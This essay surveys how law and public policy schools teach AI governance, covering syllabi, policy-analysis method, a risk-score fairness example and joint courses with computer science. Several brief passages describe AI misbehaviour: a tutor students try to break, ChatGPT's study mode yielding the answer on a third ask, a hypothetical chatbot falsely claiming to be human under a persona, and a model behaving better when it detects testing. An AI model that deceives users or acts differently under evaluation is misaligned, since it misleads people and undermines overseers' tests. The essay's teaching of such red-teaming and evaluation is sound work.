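Textbooks on AI law are starting to appear, although Levine and Todd wrote that there was none "as yet" because the subject was so new. Aspen Publishing's *AI Law and Policy* (2025) has 1,110 pages and covers both doctrine and regulation, with one chapter on product liability and negligence. Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst argue in *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook* that the field has developed enough for an ordinary lecture course with a final exam. They planned to have the book ready for autumn 2026 courses. More teachers will probably adopt casebooks as courts decide more cases, though they will still need to supplement them with new statutes.

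Some of the books law teachers now assign are about the technology itself. Salib (2026) asks students in *Law and Artificial Intelligence*, a course at Houston, to buy only a popular book on how AI works. Nguyen (2025) assigns a free textbook on deep learning, the method behind today's main AI models, for the technical part of *AI Foundations & Legal Practice*, a course at Florida.

Practising lawyers teach some of these courses. Levine and Todd work at the law firm Polsinelli, and University of Houston Law Center's *AI Regulation* (2026) lists both as adjuncts, who are usually part-time teachers. A law firm partner teaches Columbia's new course on the law of AI. Full-time professors teach the courses at Duke and Stetson, as well as Stein's course at Florida. Nobody seems to have counted how common it is for practising lawyers to teach these courses.

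Schools probably turn to practitioners because they can hire one for a single course much faster than they can appoint a professor, and because lawyers who advise clients on AI already have to keep up with the rules. Practitioners' experience also seems to affect what they teach. Houston spends two classes on terms and conditions, company AI policies and disclosures, which survey courses taught by professors often skip and which new lawyers at a firm may well encounter in their first year. Students risk seeing regulation mainly from the perspective of companies that pay for advice, and less from that of an agency or an injured person.

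## What public policy schools teach about AI

Schools of public policy and administration offer two main kinds of course on AI. One prepares officials to buy and use AI systems and to be accountable for the results. The other teaches how governments can influence the companies that develop and sell AI. Some courses fit neither description well. The first kind would probably be more useful to a future welfare commissioner, and the second to a legislator's adviser.

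### Buying AI and answering for it

Rutgers University–Newark publishes a 14-week sample syllabus for *AI for Government and Nonprofits*. Three weeks cover where public bodies use AI and how it changes who makes decisions. Another three cover how the technology works, including its tendency to generate false information. Students then study why AI projects fail, who is accountable when people use AI to make decisions, and how an agency keeps control over its suppliers. For the final project, they assess or design a way of governing AI in one organisation. Each teacher chooses the readings and assignments, so actual classes may differ.

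Procurement, the process agencies use to buy things, gets a week because an agency's control over an AI system depends heavily on the contract. Suppose a state buys software that scores welfare claims, and the contract doesn't let officials see the software's error rates or test it after an update. If the software wrongly rejects a family's claim, the agency is responsible for a decision it can't explain.

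Purdue University's eight-week online course, *Technology, AI, and Ethics in Policy and Public Administration* (Schiff, 2025), covers similar topics. It starts with a 2002 article on how computers move discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Later weeks cover accountability, procurement and auditing, and the use of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and social services. Neither the Purdue nor the Rutgers schedule has a week on regulating frontier developers.

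Carnegie Mellon University's policy school goes further into the technology. The university's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* has four courses that other schools can use for free. One teaches the software tools engineers use to run and monitor AI systems, and another covers impact assessments and audits.

### Steering AI developers and markets

DPI-685 at the Harvard Kennedy School is a clear example of a course on governing AI developers. It has no prerequisites and introduces students to how developers train and test models, what the EU and the United States have done about regulation, and how AI affects jobs, national security and competition over compute. The harms it covers range from privacy violations to AI that does research on its own and AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

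The course also treats model evaluations as a tool of government. A law can require a developer to test whether its model helps people make weapons, but the officials who write that law need to know what such a test could miss. The course description is undated, and it has no weekly schedule to show how much time students spend on these topics.

A course at the University of Chicago's Harris School includes more ethics. *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Uhl, 2025) organises most of its nine weeks around principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and students debate case studies in class. One week covers long-term risks, superintelligence and geopolitics. Teams assess the AI strategy of one part of the world for 30% of the grade, and each student writes a policy memo for 40%. No week focuses on a particular statute, though students may well read some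 for the team project.

Purdue's course *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026) is about how companies of all kinds govern the AI they use, not about regulating AI companies. Each student plays the head of AI governance at a listed company and writes a 10–12 page strategy for its board. The first required reading is about data at ExxonMobil, and binding law is one of eight topics. The course could still help a future regulator, because a rule achieves little if nobody inside the company is responsible for following it.

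An autumn seminar on AI policy at Columbia University (2026) covers what governments can regulate and what they have already tried. A former director of the White House's national AI office teaches it.

### The method of policy analysis

In policy analysis, students start from a public problem and compare ways to reduce it. They estimate what each option would cost and who would pay, then recommend one in a short memo to a decision-maker. Students in a law course on AI, by contrast, usually start from a dispute or a statute and work out what the law requires.

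Schiff's course at Purdue sets out these steps most clearly, because students spend all eight weeks on a single project. They pick a real problem, review the research, list alternatives, identify who has a stake, and study how others have handled similar cases. After a midterm draft, they develop a recommendation, assess its risks and ethics, and write the final report.

Each of the eight stages is worth ten points, so the final report counts for no more than the opening proposal. This makes it harder to pass by producing a report at the last minute. Students present five of the stages in recorded talks, and these stages make up half of the course grade. Classmates' scores determine the marks for them unless Schiff adjusts them.

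One weakness is that students assess risks and ethics only after developing a recommendation, when they may be reluctant to abandon it. The schedule also has no separate step for estimating costs, though the weekly instructions may ask for estimates.

Core courses can teach public policy students to estimate costs. George Washington University's Master of Public Administration, for example, requires economics, public budgeting, policy analysis and programme evaluation. An AI elective can build on these skills, which a law school survey course usually can't do.

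### An example: independent audits

Suppose a student is advising the chair of a state senate's technology committee on whether to support a bill that requires independent audits of frontier developers. The figures in this example are invented.

"AI is dangerous" is too vague a problem to help the chair choose between options. A better definition is that developers tell the public which safety tests they have run, and the state can't verify these statements. This definition shows a limit of the bill, because checking the reports won't help much if developers report their tests honestly but the tests are poor.

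The student then compares three options, assuming that six developers are large enough for the law to cover.

| Option | Yearly cost to developers | Yearly cost to the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety policies and test results | $4 million | $1 million | Nobody checks them |
| Publication plus independent audits | $24 million | $1 million | Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them |
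| Publication plus state inspectors | $9 million | $6 million | The state may struggle to hire experts |

Audits cost $20 million a year more than publication alone. To justify that cost by preventing a $1 billion disaster, they would have to cut the yearly chance of it by two percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.02 points, or one in 5,000, would be enough. Nobody can measure either reduction with much confidence, so an honest analyst would give the chair both numbers in the memo and explain which assumption matters most.

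The student also has to consider who pays. An average cost of $4 million a year is small for the largest developers, but it could discourage a newcomer that has just grown big enough to be covered by the law. State inspectors would cost $10 million less in total than audits, but the state's taxpayers would pay $5 million more to protect people who mostly live elsewhere.

The memo should also say what the auditors would check. Schiff and Shankar recommend an article by Jakob Mökander and colleagues that divides audits of language models into three layers: the developer's own governance, the model, and the products that use it. The first two matter most for this problem.

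The student might advise the chair to support the bill only if the state assigns the auditors and developers pay the fees through the state. That would give auditors less reason to please the companies.

Uhl also requires a plan for measuring whether the policy works, which is difficult here. If auditors find no false statements, the developers may be honest or the auditors may be lenient. The state could have a second team repeat some of the audits to see what the first team missed.

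A law class would spend more time on whether the state can regulate a developer based elsewhere, how to protect trade secrets, and who could challenge the law in court. Policy students need those answers too, because an audit requirement can't protect anyone if a court strikes it down.

The method is weakest when the possible changes are very large. Cost estimates depend on knowing roughly what the world will look like, and they don't settle whose interests should count or who has the right to decide. A Kennedy School course from autumn 2026, which the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2026) also lists, takes up such questions, beginning with who has moral status in a world transformed by AI. It argues that governing AI takes political theory as well as ethics.

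### What students learn

Very little evidence exists on whether these courses work, and most of it concerns using AI in public service. A 2026 study followed one generative AI course for Master of Public Administration students at two universities. The teachers had students use the tools, reflect on what they did and learn from one another, partly to keep students from leaving their thinking to the software.

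The study found signs that students learned about ethical use, applications and practical skills. Some resisted the active-learning requirements, even though they could name areas in which they had grown a lot. But the data came from only 22 students, apparently with no comparison group, so the students might have learned as much from an ordinary seminar or from using AI at work. For scale, NASPAA (2026) lists 215 accredited programmes at 200 schools.

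Another study comes closer to a controlled test by comparing two cohorts in a policy seminar for the same degree, only one of which worked with AI on a policy analysis. The AI cohort documented more consistently how it checked evidence, considered more perspectives and gave more coherent reasons for its choices. Students also compared their preferred option with the one that AI recommended on selected criteria, and the differences exposed biases in their judgement.

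These results are encouraging, but the cohorts may have differed in other ways, and the researchers judged the work qualitatively. Better papers also don't prove that students learned more, because the AI may have supplied some of the improvement. A stronger test would be to have both groups analyse a new problem without AI a few months later.

*Leveraging ChatGPT in public sector human resource management education* describes an earlier attempt in which 24 students used ChatGPT to draft job descriptions and workplace policies, edited the drafts, and reflected on the process. Students reported a positive experience, and some had already started using the tool at work. In the first semester, though, they struggled to identify which parts of ChatGPT's output mattered, and that is arguably the skill a public manager needs most.

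No one seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI course in a policy school, or any study of whether students who take a course on AI developers go on to write better policy.

### Five dimensions of AI literacy

*Preparing the Next Generation of AI-Savvy Public Affairs Professionals* (Schwoerer and Luna-Reyes, 2026) proposes a framework for what every student should know about AI. It has five dimensions: cognitive, practical, critical, ethical and civic. The first four come from earlier research, and Schwoerer and Luna-Reyes added the civic one to reflect the values of public affairs.

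The welfare software shows roughly how the dimensions differ. Cognitive literacy would include knowing that the score is a prediction from past cases, and practical literacy would include being able to use the system. An official with critical literacy would ask whether the supplier's accuracy figures hold for the state's own claimants. Ethical literacy would help the official judge whether the remaining errors are fair to the people they affect. Civic literacy would cover whether claimants had a say before the agency bought the software, and whether they can appeal to a person.

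The civic dimension is the most distinctive part of the proposal. *Toward a New AI Literacy* (2026), a University of Denver chapter aimed more at information professionals, also has five areas, but it covers effects on society under ethics rather than in a separate civic area. That is a reasonable choice. A separate civic area makes it harder for a public affairs school to skip questions of participation and appeal, but its boundary with ethics will often be unclear.

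The framework is mainly about using AI well in public service rather than governing AI developers. It is a proposal and needs testing before anyone can say that graduates who meet it make better decisions.

### Whether AI should be a core course

Only one of the 200 programmes in the review described earlier had a core course that explicitly covered AI governance. The main argument for requiring one is that AI will widely affect officials' work. Jeremy Weinstein, the Kennedy School's dean, expects AI to have a massive impact on every policy area, according to Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser who now teaches at the school, doesn't think everyone has to be a technical expert but wants "everybody to have a framework and a sense of priority" for AI.

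Business schools show that requiring an AI course is feasible. Yale is adding an AI foundations course to its MBA core, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *To Turn Managers Into Builders, Yale SOM Makes Over Its MBA Core*. Students will learn to build AI agents and applications. Later core courses will cover AI's effects on society, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of management*, but most of the teaching seems to be training in using AI.

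The first objection is that the curriculum is already full. George Washington University's degree takes 40 credits: 25 in required courses, at least nine in a policy field and at least three in electives. A three-credit AI requirement would use up the remaining three, and any further requirement would have to replace a subject such as statistics or budgeting, which officials who evaluate AI systems also need.

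The content also goes out of date. Only one of the required readings in Schiff and Shankar's spring 2026 course dates from 2025, and the rest are older. This is a bigger problem for a core course, which may need several teachers and a committee's approval for major changes, than for an elective, whose teacher can rewrite the reading list at any time.

A core course could partly meet this objection by concentrating on ideas that last. Schiff's students still start with an article from 2002, and the question of who holds discretion when a computer decides is still as relevant as it was then. Claremont Graduate University's *Policy Design and Implementation* similarly argues that AI may make many current policies obsolete but that the craft of policy analysis remains indispensable.

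Schools would also need enough people to teach AI governance. *From colleagues to conferences* (2026) reports a survey of public affairs instructors in which nearly 88% of respondents had taken part in some training or other learning about AI. Only 92 people responded to the 4,208 emails sent, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey was about using AI in teaching, not about teaching AI governance.

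One compromise is a shorter requirement. Columbia University's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Policy* course is worth only 1.5 points, although students must take a computing course first.

Schools can also add AI to required courses. Purdue is doing this for undergraduates across the university. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Purdue reworked nearly 200 plans of study to include AI competency without raising the 120 credits needed for a degree. The ChatGPT exercises in human resource management were also part of a required course.

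Embedding works well for topics that fit naturally into an existing course. Students in a budgeting class can estimate the cost of an AI contract, and those in a programme evaluation class can test whether a scoring system reduced errors. The regulation of AI developers has no obvious place in most core curricula, so a school that relies on embedding could easily leave it out. Using the audit bill as a case in the required policy analysis course would be an easy way to introduce every student to the subject, while an elective could cover it in depth.

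## How much of the technology students must learn

A school that adds AI governance to its curriculum also has to decide how much of the technology to teach. Some courses spend one class on it, while others have students write code and train a model.

### From one class to a term of programming

At George Mason, Ferraro and Jaffer cover the technology in the first of their 13 classes, which also gives an overview of policy problems. Students read about 33 pages on how AI works. Half of these come from a jargon-free guide to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

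Levine and Todd spend two 75-minute classes at Houston on the technology, so that practising lawyers can follow some of the jargon and spot issues. Most of the reading comes from a Ray Kurzweil book that the syllabus dates to 1992. An 18-minute video covers neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's chatbots. A lawyer with this preparation could probably follow a judge's account of how a company trained its model, but would struggle to question an expert about a safety test.

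A primer can demand more than this. Open Casebook's *Introduction to AI* assigns part of a law review article by David Lehr and Paul Ohm on what legal scholars should learn about machine learning. Students discuss how machine learning differs from ordinary programming and what legal problems the difference creates. For example, a court can read a rule that a programmer wrote, but a trained model may contain no such rule.

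*The Law of Artificial Intelligence* at Columbia Law School goes further, though it lists no programming. It pairs technical tutorials with legal doctrine. Students learn how developers train language models and how AI agents work, then apply this to discrimination, liability, intellectual property and national security. Columbia Law School described the course in the same terms in spring 2026, although the news report on it suggested that it was only about law firms adopting AI.

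Columbia University's generative AI course for students of international and public affairs covers language models and deep learning, as well as bias, jobs and regulation. It meets only four times, in October and November 2026, so students probably get little practice with any of these ideas.

Harvard Kennedy School teaches generative AI at two levels. *The Science and Implications of Generative AI* (DPI-681M) is a short course for students from many backgrounds. The open online version aims to help people explain generative AI "at a conceptual level" and take part in policy debates about it.

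DPI-681 lasts a full semester and is more technical. Students pay about $20 for access to the AI models they use in assignments, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The Harvard Gazette reports that they write code in Python and also "vibe code", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting an AI write it. In one lab, they built simulated callers to train 911 operators.

Sharad Goel, a computer scientist, and Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist, taught DPI-681 to 100 students in spring 2026. In a Harvard Kennedy School webinar, they described an assignment in which students build an AI tutor, try to make it misbehave and then try to fix it. Goel used ChatGPT's study mode to show why this is hard. The mode is meant to help students solve a problem without giving them the answer, but it gave him the answer the third time he asked.

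Nguyen's course at Florida goes deeper into how models learn. In the first six of its 13 weeks, students read 11 chapters of Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*. They start with the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, and learn why it can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. A perceptron separates yes from no with a single straight line, which can't be done for these cases, but a network with more layers can separate them.

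Students then learn how developers train larger networks by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numbers to reduce its errors. The video that Houston's students watch appears in the second week of Nguyen's course, and four more weeks of technical material follow. The other seven weeks cover law and policy.

This is a lot for two credits. The syllabus specifies at least four hours of preparation a week, and in some weeks students have to read two textbook chapters as well as do homework.

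The University of Hong Kong's *Computing for Lawyers* teaches law undergraduates Python from the beginning. Six of its ten sessions in early 2026 introduced programming, three covered machine learning and one was for review. Students finish by training a simple model on real legal data. The listed topics don't include language models or regulation, so a student could complete the course without learning how ChatGPT works. The university also offers a data analytics course without programming and another course for students who already have some experience.

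Law schools have taught programming in several ways. In *Teaching Technology to (Future) Lawyers*, Barczentewicz (2021) describes a University of Iowa course that taught Python and basic statistics through individual problem sets. The University of Pittsburgh expected students to know Python already or learn it on their own in the first few weeks. Stanford used Epilog, a language close to symbolic logic that is easy for beginners but has little use outside teaching.

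The table compares what six of the courses expect.

| Course | Technical preparation | Programming | Graded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | None | None | Two closed-book exams |
| Columbia Law School | None | None listed | Paper |
| Kennedy School, DPI-681M | Basic probability recommended | None listed | Projects and other assignments |
| Kennedy School, DPI-681 | Programming recommended | Python, with help from AI | Technical assignments |
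| Florida | A short Python course, unless waived | Basic Python | Homework 30%, panels 20%, exam 50% |
| Hong Kong | None | Python from the beginning | Quizzes 40%, participation 10%, exam 50% |

### A language-processing course for law graduates

*Teaching Natural Language Processing in Law School* (Braun, 2024) describes a course on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The course is more practical than Columbia's but less mathematical than Florida's. It is an elective in a Master of Laws programme at a public university in Germany, and students need no background in computing.

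The course takes 140 hours over about 15 weeks, including 56 hours of lectures and tutorials. Students learn how programs find names in a text, sort documents and generate new text. In one tutorial they analyse the same contracts with a specialist legal tool, a cloud service and ChatGPT, then compare the results.

Braun simplified the subject in two main ways. The lectures leave out the mathematical details, including the algorithms that adjust a model during training. In the tutorials, students change the settings in prepared notebooks, which are documents containing runnable code, and see how the results change, instead of writing complete programs.

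Half the grade comes from an exam and half from a project in groups of two or three. Each group gets a collection of texts and a problem to solve. The students write rules for labelling the texts, apply the labels, and train a model to extract the information they need. The labelling rules, the model and the written report each count for 30% of the project grade, and a presentation counts for 10%.

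Labelling is a particularly good exercise for lawyers. Suppose a group wants a model to find the sentence in each judgment that gives the main reason for the decision. Two students may well choose different sentences, so the group has to agree on what counts as the main reason before a model can learn to find it. Students see that a model's training data can contain contestable legal judgements, which is easy to miss when a company reports that its model is 95% accurate.

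A later lecture makes a related point about programs that forecast court cases. Predicting what a court will decide is different from predicting the right decision, because a model trained on past judgments also learns the mistakes in them.

Braun writes that the course "has proven to be successful" over three years, but gives no exam results or student ratings, so it is unclear how much students learned. A law programme can evidently keep running such a course for three years in much the same form. Some of the material is dated, such as a tutorial that uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

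### An example: error rates in a risk score

Braun's course and those at Florida and Hong Kong all teach students how to measure a model's errors. Lawyers can use this knowledge directly, and it requires only arithmetic. For example, some courts use a risk score to flag defendants who seem likely to commit another crime. If two groups reoffend at different rates, the score generally can't be equally accurate for both in every sense.

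Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores of this kind. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* connects four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
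- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

The formula is:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A teacher can show where it comes from by counting people. Suppose Group A has 1,000 defendants and a base rate of 0.5, so 500 of them reoffend. With an FNR of 0.3, the score misses 150 reoffenders and flags the other 350. With a PPV of 0.7, those 350 must be 70% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people, 150 of whom don't reoffend. Since 500 people in the group don't reoffend, the FPR is 150 out of 500, or 0.30.

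Group B has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

In both groups, 70% of flagged people reoffend, and the score misses an equal share of reoffenders in each group. But among people who don't reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged.

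Treating the groups differently to fix this would create another inequality. If the court raises Group B's false positive rate to 0.30 and still catches 140 reoffenders, it will flag 240 people in Group B who don't reoffend. Only 37% of the people flagged in that group would then reoffend, compared with 70% in Group A. If the court instead lowers Group A's false positive rate to 0.075, and 70% of the people flagged in that group still reoffend, the score will miss 82.5% of Group A's reoffenders. A better score would make fewer errors, but the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

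Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had cited its unequal error rates as evidence of racial bias. Chouldechova showed that such differences follow when a score has the same predictive value for groups with different reoffending rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, then by the formula the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

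This raises a more precise legal question about disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Lawyers have to ask which difference in errors the law should treat as discrimination, and whether the purpose of the score can justify it. A defendant's lawyer would probably point to the unequal false positive rates, the company that sells the score would point to the equal positive predictive values, and both could be citing correct numbers.

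The answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can cause disparate impact when people with high scores receive stricter penalties. If a high score only led to an offer of help finding a job, the same errors would do much less harm. A legislator who only requires a score to be "equally accurate" for all groups leaves this choice to a court or the company.

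The formula can't show whether the base rates are accurate. Recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest, so lawyers also need to ask how the data were collected.

### How much depth is enough

Students can work through this example without writing any code, which supports the view that law courses need only limited technical content. In Johnson and Shen's 2021 article on teaching AI and law, Shen, the professor of the two, tells colleagues that the subject is basically "about the law and not about the technology". Most law professors have no training in AI, and few schools could offer a course if they had to wait for one who did. Shen brought in guest speakers for technical expertise and thinks teachers should admit when they don't know an answer.

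Johnson, who took Shen's course as a student, adds that students don't need a technical background to take such a course. A history graduate may notice a precedent that an engineer would miss. But that doesn't mean students can ignore the technology, which Shen spent many hours studying.

Barczentewicz argues more broadly that learning advanced technical skills can take a law student at least as much effort as mastering a core law subject, and that most lawyers will never use them. A small number of software companies can serve a very large number of lawyers, so few lawyers need to build the tools themselves. Barczentewicz also predicted that automation would change programming even faster than legal work. That prediction has held up well. Goel said in the Kennedy School webinar that AI assistants let his team write code ten times as fast.

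The argument is weaker against technical teaching in AI governance courses. Barczentewicz's article leaves out the teaching of technology law and regulation. It divides lawyers into three groups: those who need only basic skills, those who need to know how the technology works, and a small minority who need to program. Lawyers who work on technology regulation are in the second group, and they benefit from knowing about the technology much as construction lawyers benefit from knowing about buildings. Barczentewicz thinks all lawyers should learn the fundamentals of statistics, which would help them understand the risk score.

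The case for more technical teaching is strongest when a rule is about the technology itself. Columbia Law School's course description makes this point about regulatory design and the duty of care. Suppose a bill requires developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, and one developer reports that its model refused all 500 test questions. A student who had tried to break an AI tutor would ask how many times the testers rephrased each question, since a model that refuses once may answer on the third attempt. The student should also ask whether the testers tried the model without its safeguards, because people who can download a model may be able to remove them.

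Rules on access to models raise similar problems. An outside tester who can only send questions to a model can't examine its internal workings or retrain it to see what else it can do. A law that promises auditors "access" without saying what kind could leave them unable to check what legislators care about. A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and a lawyer can't judge that from the statute's text.

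Guest speakers and expert witnesses can help answer these questions, but someone has to know enough to ask the questions. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies the rules would bind. An official who relies entirely on their advice may not notice what they leave out.

But students can answer all of these questions without writing Python or working through the mathematics of gradient descent. For most students of AI governance, the best use of limited time is probably to learn how developers train models, practise measuring errors, and spend a few hours trying to make a model fail. Learning to program makes more sense for those who want to run evaluations themselves or do empirical research.

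AI tools make this practical work easier to offer, but students may learn less from it. Barczentewicz warned that students who use "no-code" software might learn only how to click through a product that will soon be obsolete. The same could happen in a course where an AI writes the code. Goel worries that junior engineers who rely on coding assistants won't develop the skills they need to use those assistants well. Teachers could reduce the risk by grading students both on whether a tool works and on how well they explain its failures.

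### What students retain

There is very little evidence on which of these approaches works best. Barczentewicz ended his 2021 article with open questions, including whether lawyers who had learned programming were better at typical legal tasks. No one seems to have published an answer since, or a test of how much law or policy students remember from a technical course on AI.

Studies of other learners offer some clues. *We Are AI* (2025) reports on a course of the same name for adults without a technical background. Participants' average rating of their own understanding of responsible AI rose from about 4 to about 6 out of 10. However, only 30 people in two groups completed the surveys both before and after the course, and higher self-ratings don't show that participants knew more.

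*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) evaluated a course open to the whole University of Texas community. Participants' average self-ratings rose on all ten questions about AI literacy. But they rated their earlier knowledge only after taking the course, when they had reason to think they had improved.

Test results can be less encouraging. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) studied trainees in a robotics programme who did significantly better on quizzes after each unit but showed no significant improvement on two broader tests of AI literacy. One of the two groups had only 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a real gain. The trainees may also have learned what the quizzes covered without being able to apply it more widely. A law school that grades only on quizzes about its own lectures might not find out whether its students can apply what they learned.

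*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) shows how to run a better study. Researchers randomly assigned students in a compulsory introductory computing course to four versions of a lesson on using AI for learning. The students took one test immediately and another about six weeks later, on paper and without AI, during the final exam. Law schools could use the same design to compare a short primer with a hands-on course. In one question on the delayed test, students could get a risk score with new base rates and work out which group has more false positives.

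## Courses that put law, policy and computer science students together

Law and policy students can also learn about the technology from classmates who already know it. Several universities now run joint courses, in which students from different schools take classes together and sometimes work together on assignments. These courses are harder to run than ordinary ones because the schools keep different calendars, use different grading scales and expect different kinds of work.

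### How Stanford's course is set up

Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* met twice a week in a law school classroom in autumn 2025. The course is cross-listed, so students could register and earn credit through their own school or department.

The course has no prerequisites. The teachers cover the technical background in class, starting with how developers train large models and adapt them afterwards. They also assign a lot of reading from outside each student's field. The reading for the class on fairness is 218 pages long and ranges from mathematical papers to a 92-page law journal article.

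Four people teach the course. Nate Persily is a law professor, and Rob Reich is a political philosopher who had just spent a year advising the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing advanced models. Sanmi Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, was a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Stanford Law School lists the course again for autumn 2026 with the same teachers, though the assignments may have changed since the 2025 syllabus.

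### Different work for law students

Students from outside the law school have three main assignments, each worth 30% of the grade. They write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, a policy memo in groups of up to three, and a report for what the syllabus calls a technical governance lab. Attendance makes up the other 10%. These students therefore have to defend a position on values and design a test for an AI model, whether they study computing or political science.

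Persily grades the Stanford Law School students separately, on a research paper of at least 25 pages. They also have to work on a group memo, which is graded pass-fail, but they don't have to write the philosophy paper or do the lab, so they can finish the course without designing an evaluation. This is a pity, because they are probably the best placed to judge whether a test would satisfy a statute.

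The syllabus also doesn't require the memo groups to mix disciplines, so students can do all their group work with people from their own department unless the detailed memo instructions add such a rule.

### The technical governance lab, step by step

In the lab, students design a test for a foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can build products on. They choose a capability such as deception or persuasion, criticise the existing tests, propose a better one and explain how regulators could use it. Each group writes a report of 8 to 15 pages, depending on its size. Students can earn extra credit by trying the test on a few models.

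Suppose a group chooses the risk that customer service chatbots will pretend to be human. Someone in debt might reveal more to an adviser they believed was human, or trust the advice more. The risk is relevant to policy because the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

**Criticising existing tests.** An existing test might ask "Are you an AI?" at the start of 200 conversations, and the model might answer yes every time. Real customers may ask less directly, for instance whether they can speak to the same person tomorrow, or may ask late in a conversation, after the company has told the chatbot to call itself Anna. The law is about whether people know what they are talking to, but the test only measures how the model answers one question. Researchers call this a validity problem. If the test questions are public,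 the model may also have seen them in training, which is known as data contamination. The Stanford lecture on evaluations, a month before the lab is due, covers both problems.

**Designing a better test.** The group writes 400 conversations that ask the question in different ways and at different points. In half of them, the chatbot has instructions to use a human name and job title. The metric is the share of conversations in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is human. Two students judge each conversation separately, and the group keeps some of the conversations unpublished to limit contamination. The results might look like this:

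| Chatbot's instructions | Conversations | Claimed or implied it was human | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human persona | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Human name and job title | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Total | 400 | 32 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% is misleading because it depends on how many conversations of each kind the group chose to include. The 15% is more useful, though with 200 conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 21%.

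The group might propose a rule that chatbots with human names may fail the test in at most 1% of conversations. It then has to decide how many conversations a regulator should run. A model that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, has a 36% chance of getting through 50 conversations without a failure (0.98^50), but only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300. Demanding a perfect score over 300 conversations would be too strict, though, since a model that fails only 0.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once. A sensible rule would use a larger test and allow a few failures.

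The rule must also specify who is responsible when one company builds the model and another instructs it to act as Anna, a question that a computing student might not think of. A law student might not notice that 50 conversations are too few.

Finally, the students have to critique their own design. In this example, they might point out that invented customers differ from real ones, or that a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

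### How other universities combine the students

The University of Pittsburgh's course in applied legal data analytics is an early documented example. *A Law School Course in Applied Legal Analytics and AI* (Savelka, Grabmair and Ashley, 2020) describes how the course was taught twice to law students and students from technical departments. The law students learned some programming and experimental design before small mixed teams applied machine learning to a legal problem.

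*Spring 2019 Course Website* (Grabmair and Ashley, 2019) describes a course shared by two universities, which met at Carnegie Mellon on Mondays and at Pittsburgh's law school on Wednesdays. Students completed three programming assignments and one in legal research and writing, then formed teams of "lawyers" and "engineers" for the final project. Most of the course was about using AI to analyse legal texts, though it also covered fairness, privacy and liability for autonomous vehicles.

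Oxford's master's-level course for law and computer science students began in 2019. Williams and Janeček explain in *LawTech Education* that the university caps enrolment so that half the students come from each discipline. At least one teacher from each department takes part in every session. The first three of the 16 seminars introduce the students to each other's disciplines, which seems worthwhile given how easily lawyers and computer scientists misunderstand each other. For example, Janeček, Williams and Keep write in *Education for the Provision of Technologically Enhanced Legal Services* that a lawyer who says "You can't do this" usually means that it is illegal, while a computer scientist usually means that it is impossible.

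Alongside the seminars, teams of three law students and three computing students spend about five months building a legal technology product. They pitch an idea, submit a timeline, report on progress and rehearse before presenting the product as if to investors. Industry mentors joined in the second year and now support the teams throughout. One team built a tool that looks for contradictions in contracts, according to Oxford University's *Law and Computer Science*. The projects prepare students well for work in legal technology but less well for regulating AI. Eight of the seminars are closer to governance because they cover problems that technology raises in areas such as employment, competition and criminal law.

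At Virginia, the law professor Thomas Nachbar and the computer scientist David Evans teach LAW 7127 and CS 4501 jointly. Evans helped with an earlier law school version in spring 2025, in which students built their own chatbots. Nachbar wants future lawyers to "know what kinds of questions to start asking" when they get a case about AI (Evans, 2025, *New Classes Explore Promise and Predicaments of Artificial Intelligence*).

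The joint version has stricter entry requirements than Stanford's. Computing students must have passed a course in algorithms or computer systems and be able to work through a machine learning software tutorial on their own, but they don't need a background in law. Mixed teams complete three projects in the first half of the term and a larger one in the second. Nachbar and Evans also have each student write short reflections on what they learned from the projects.

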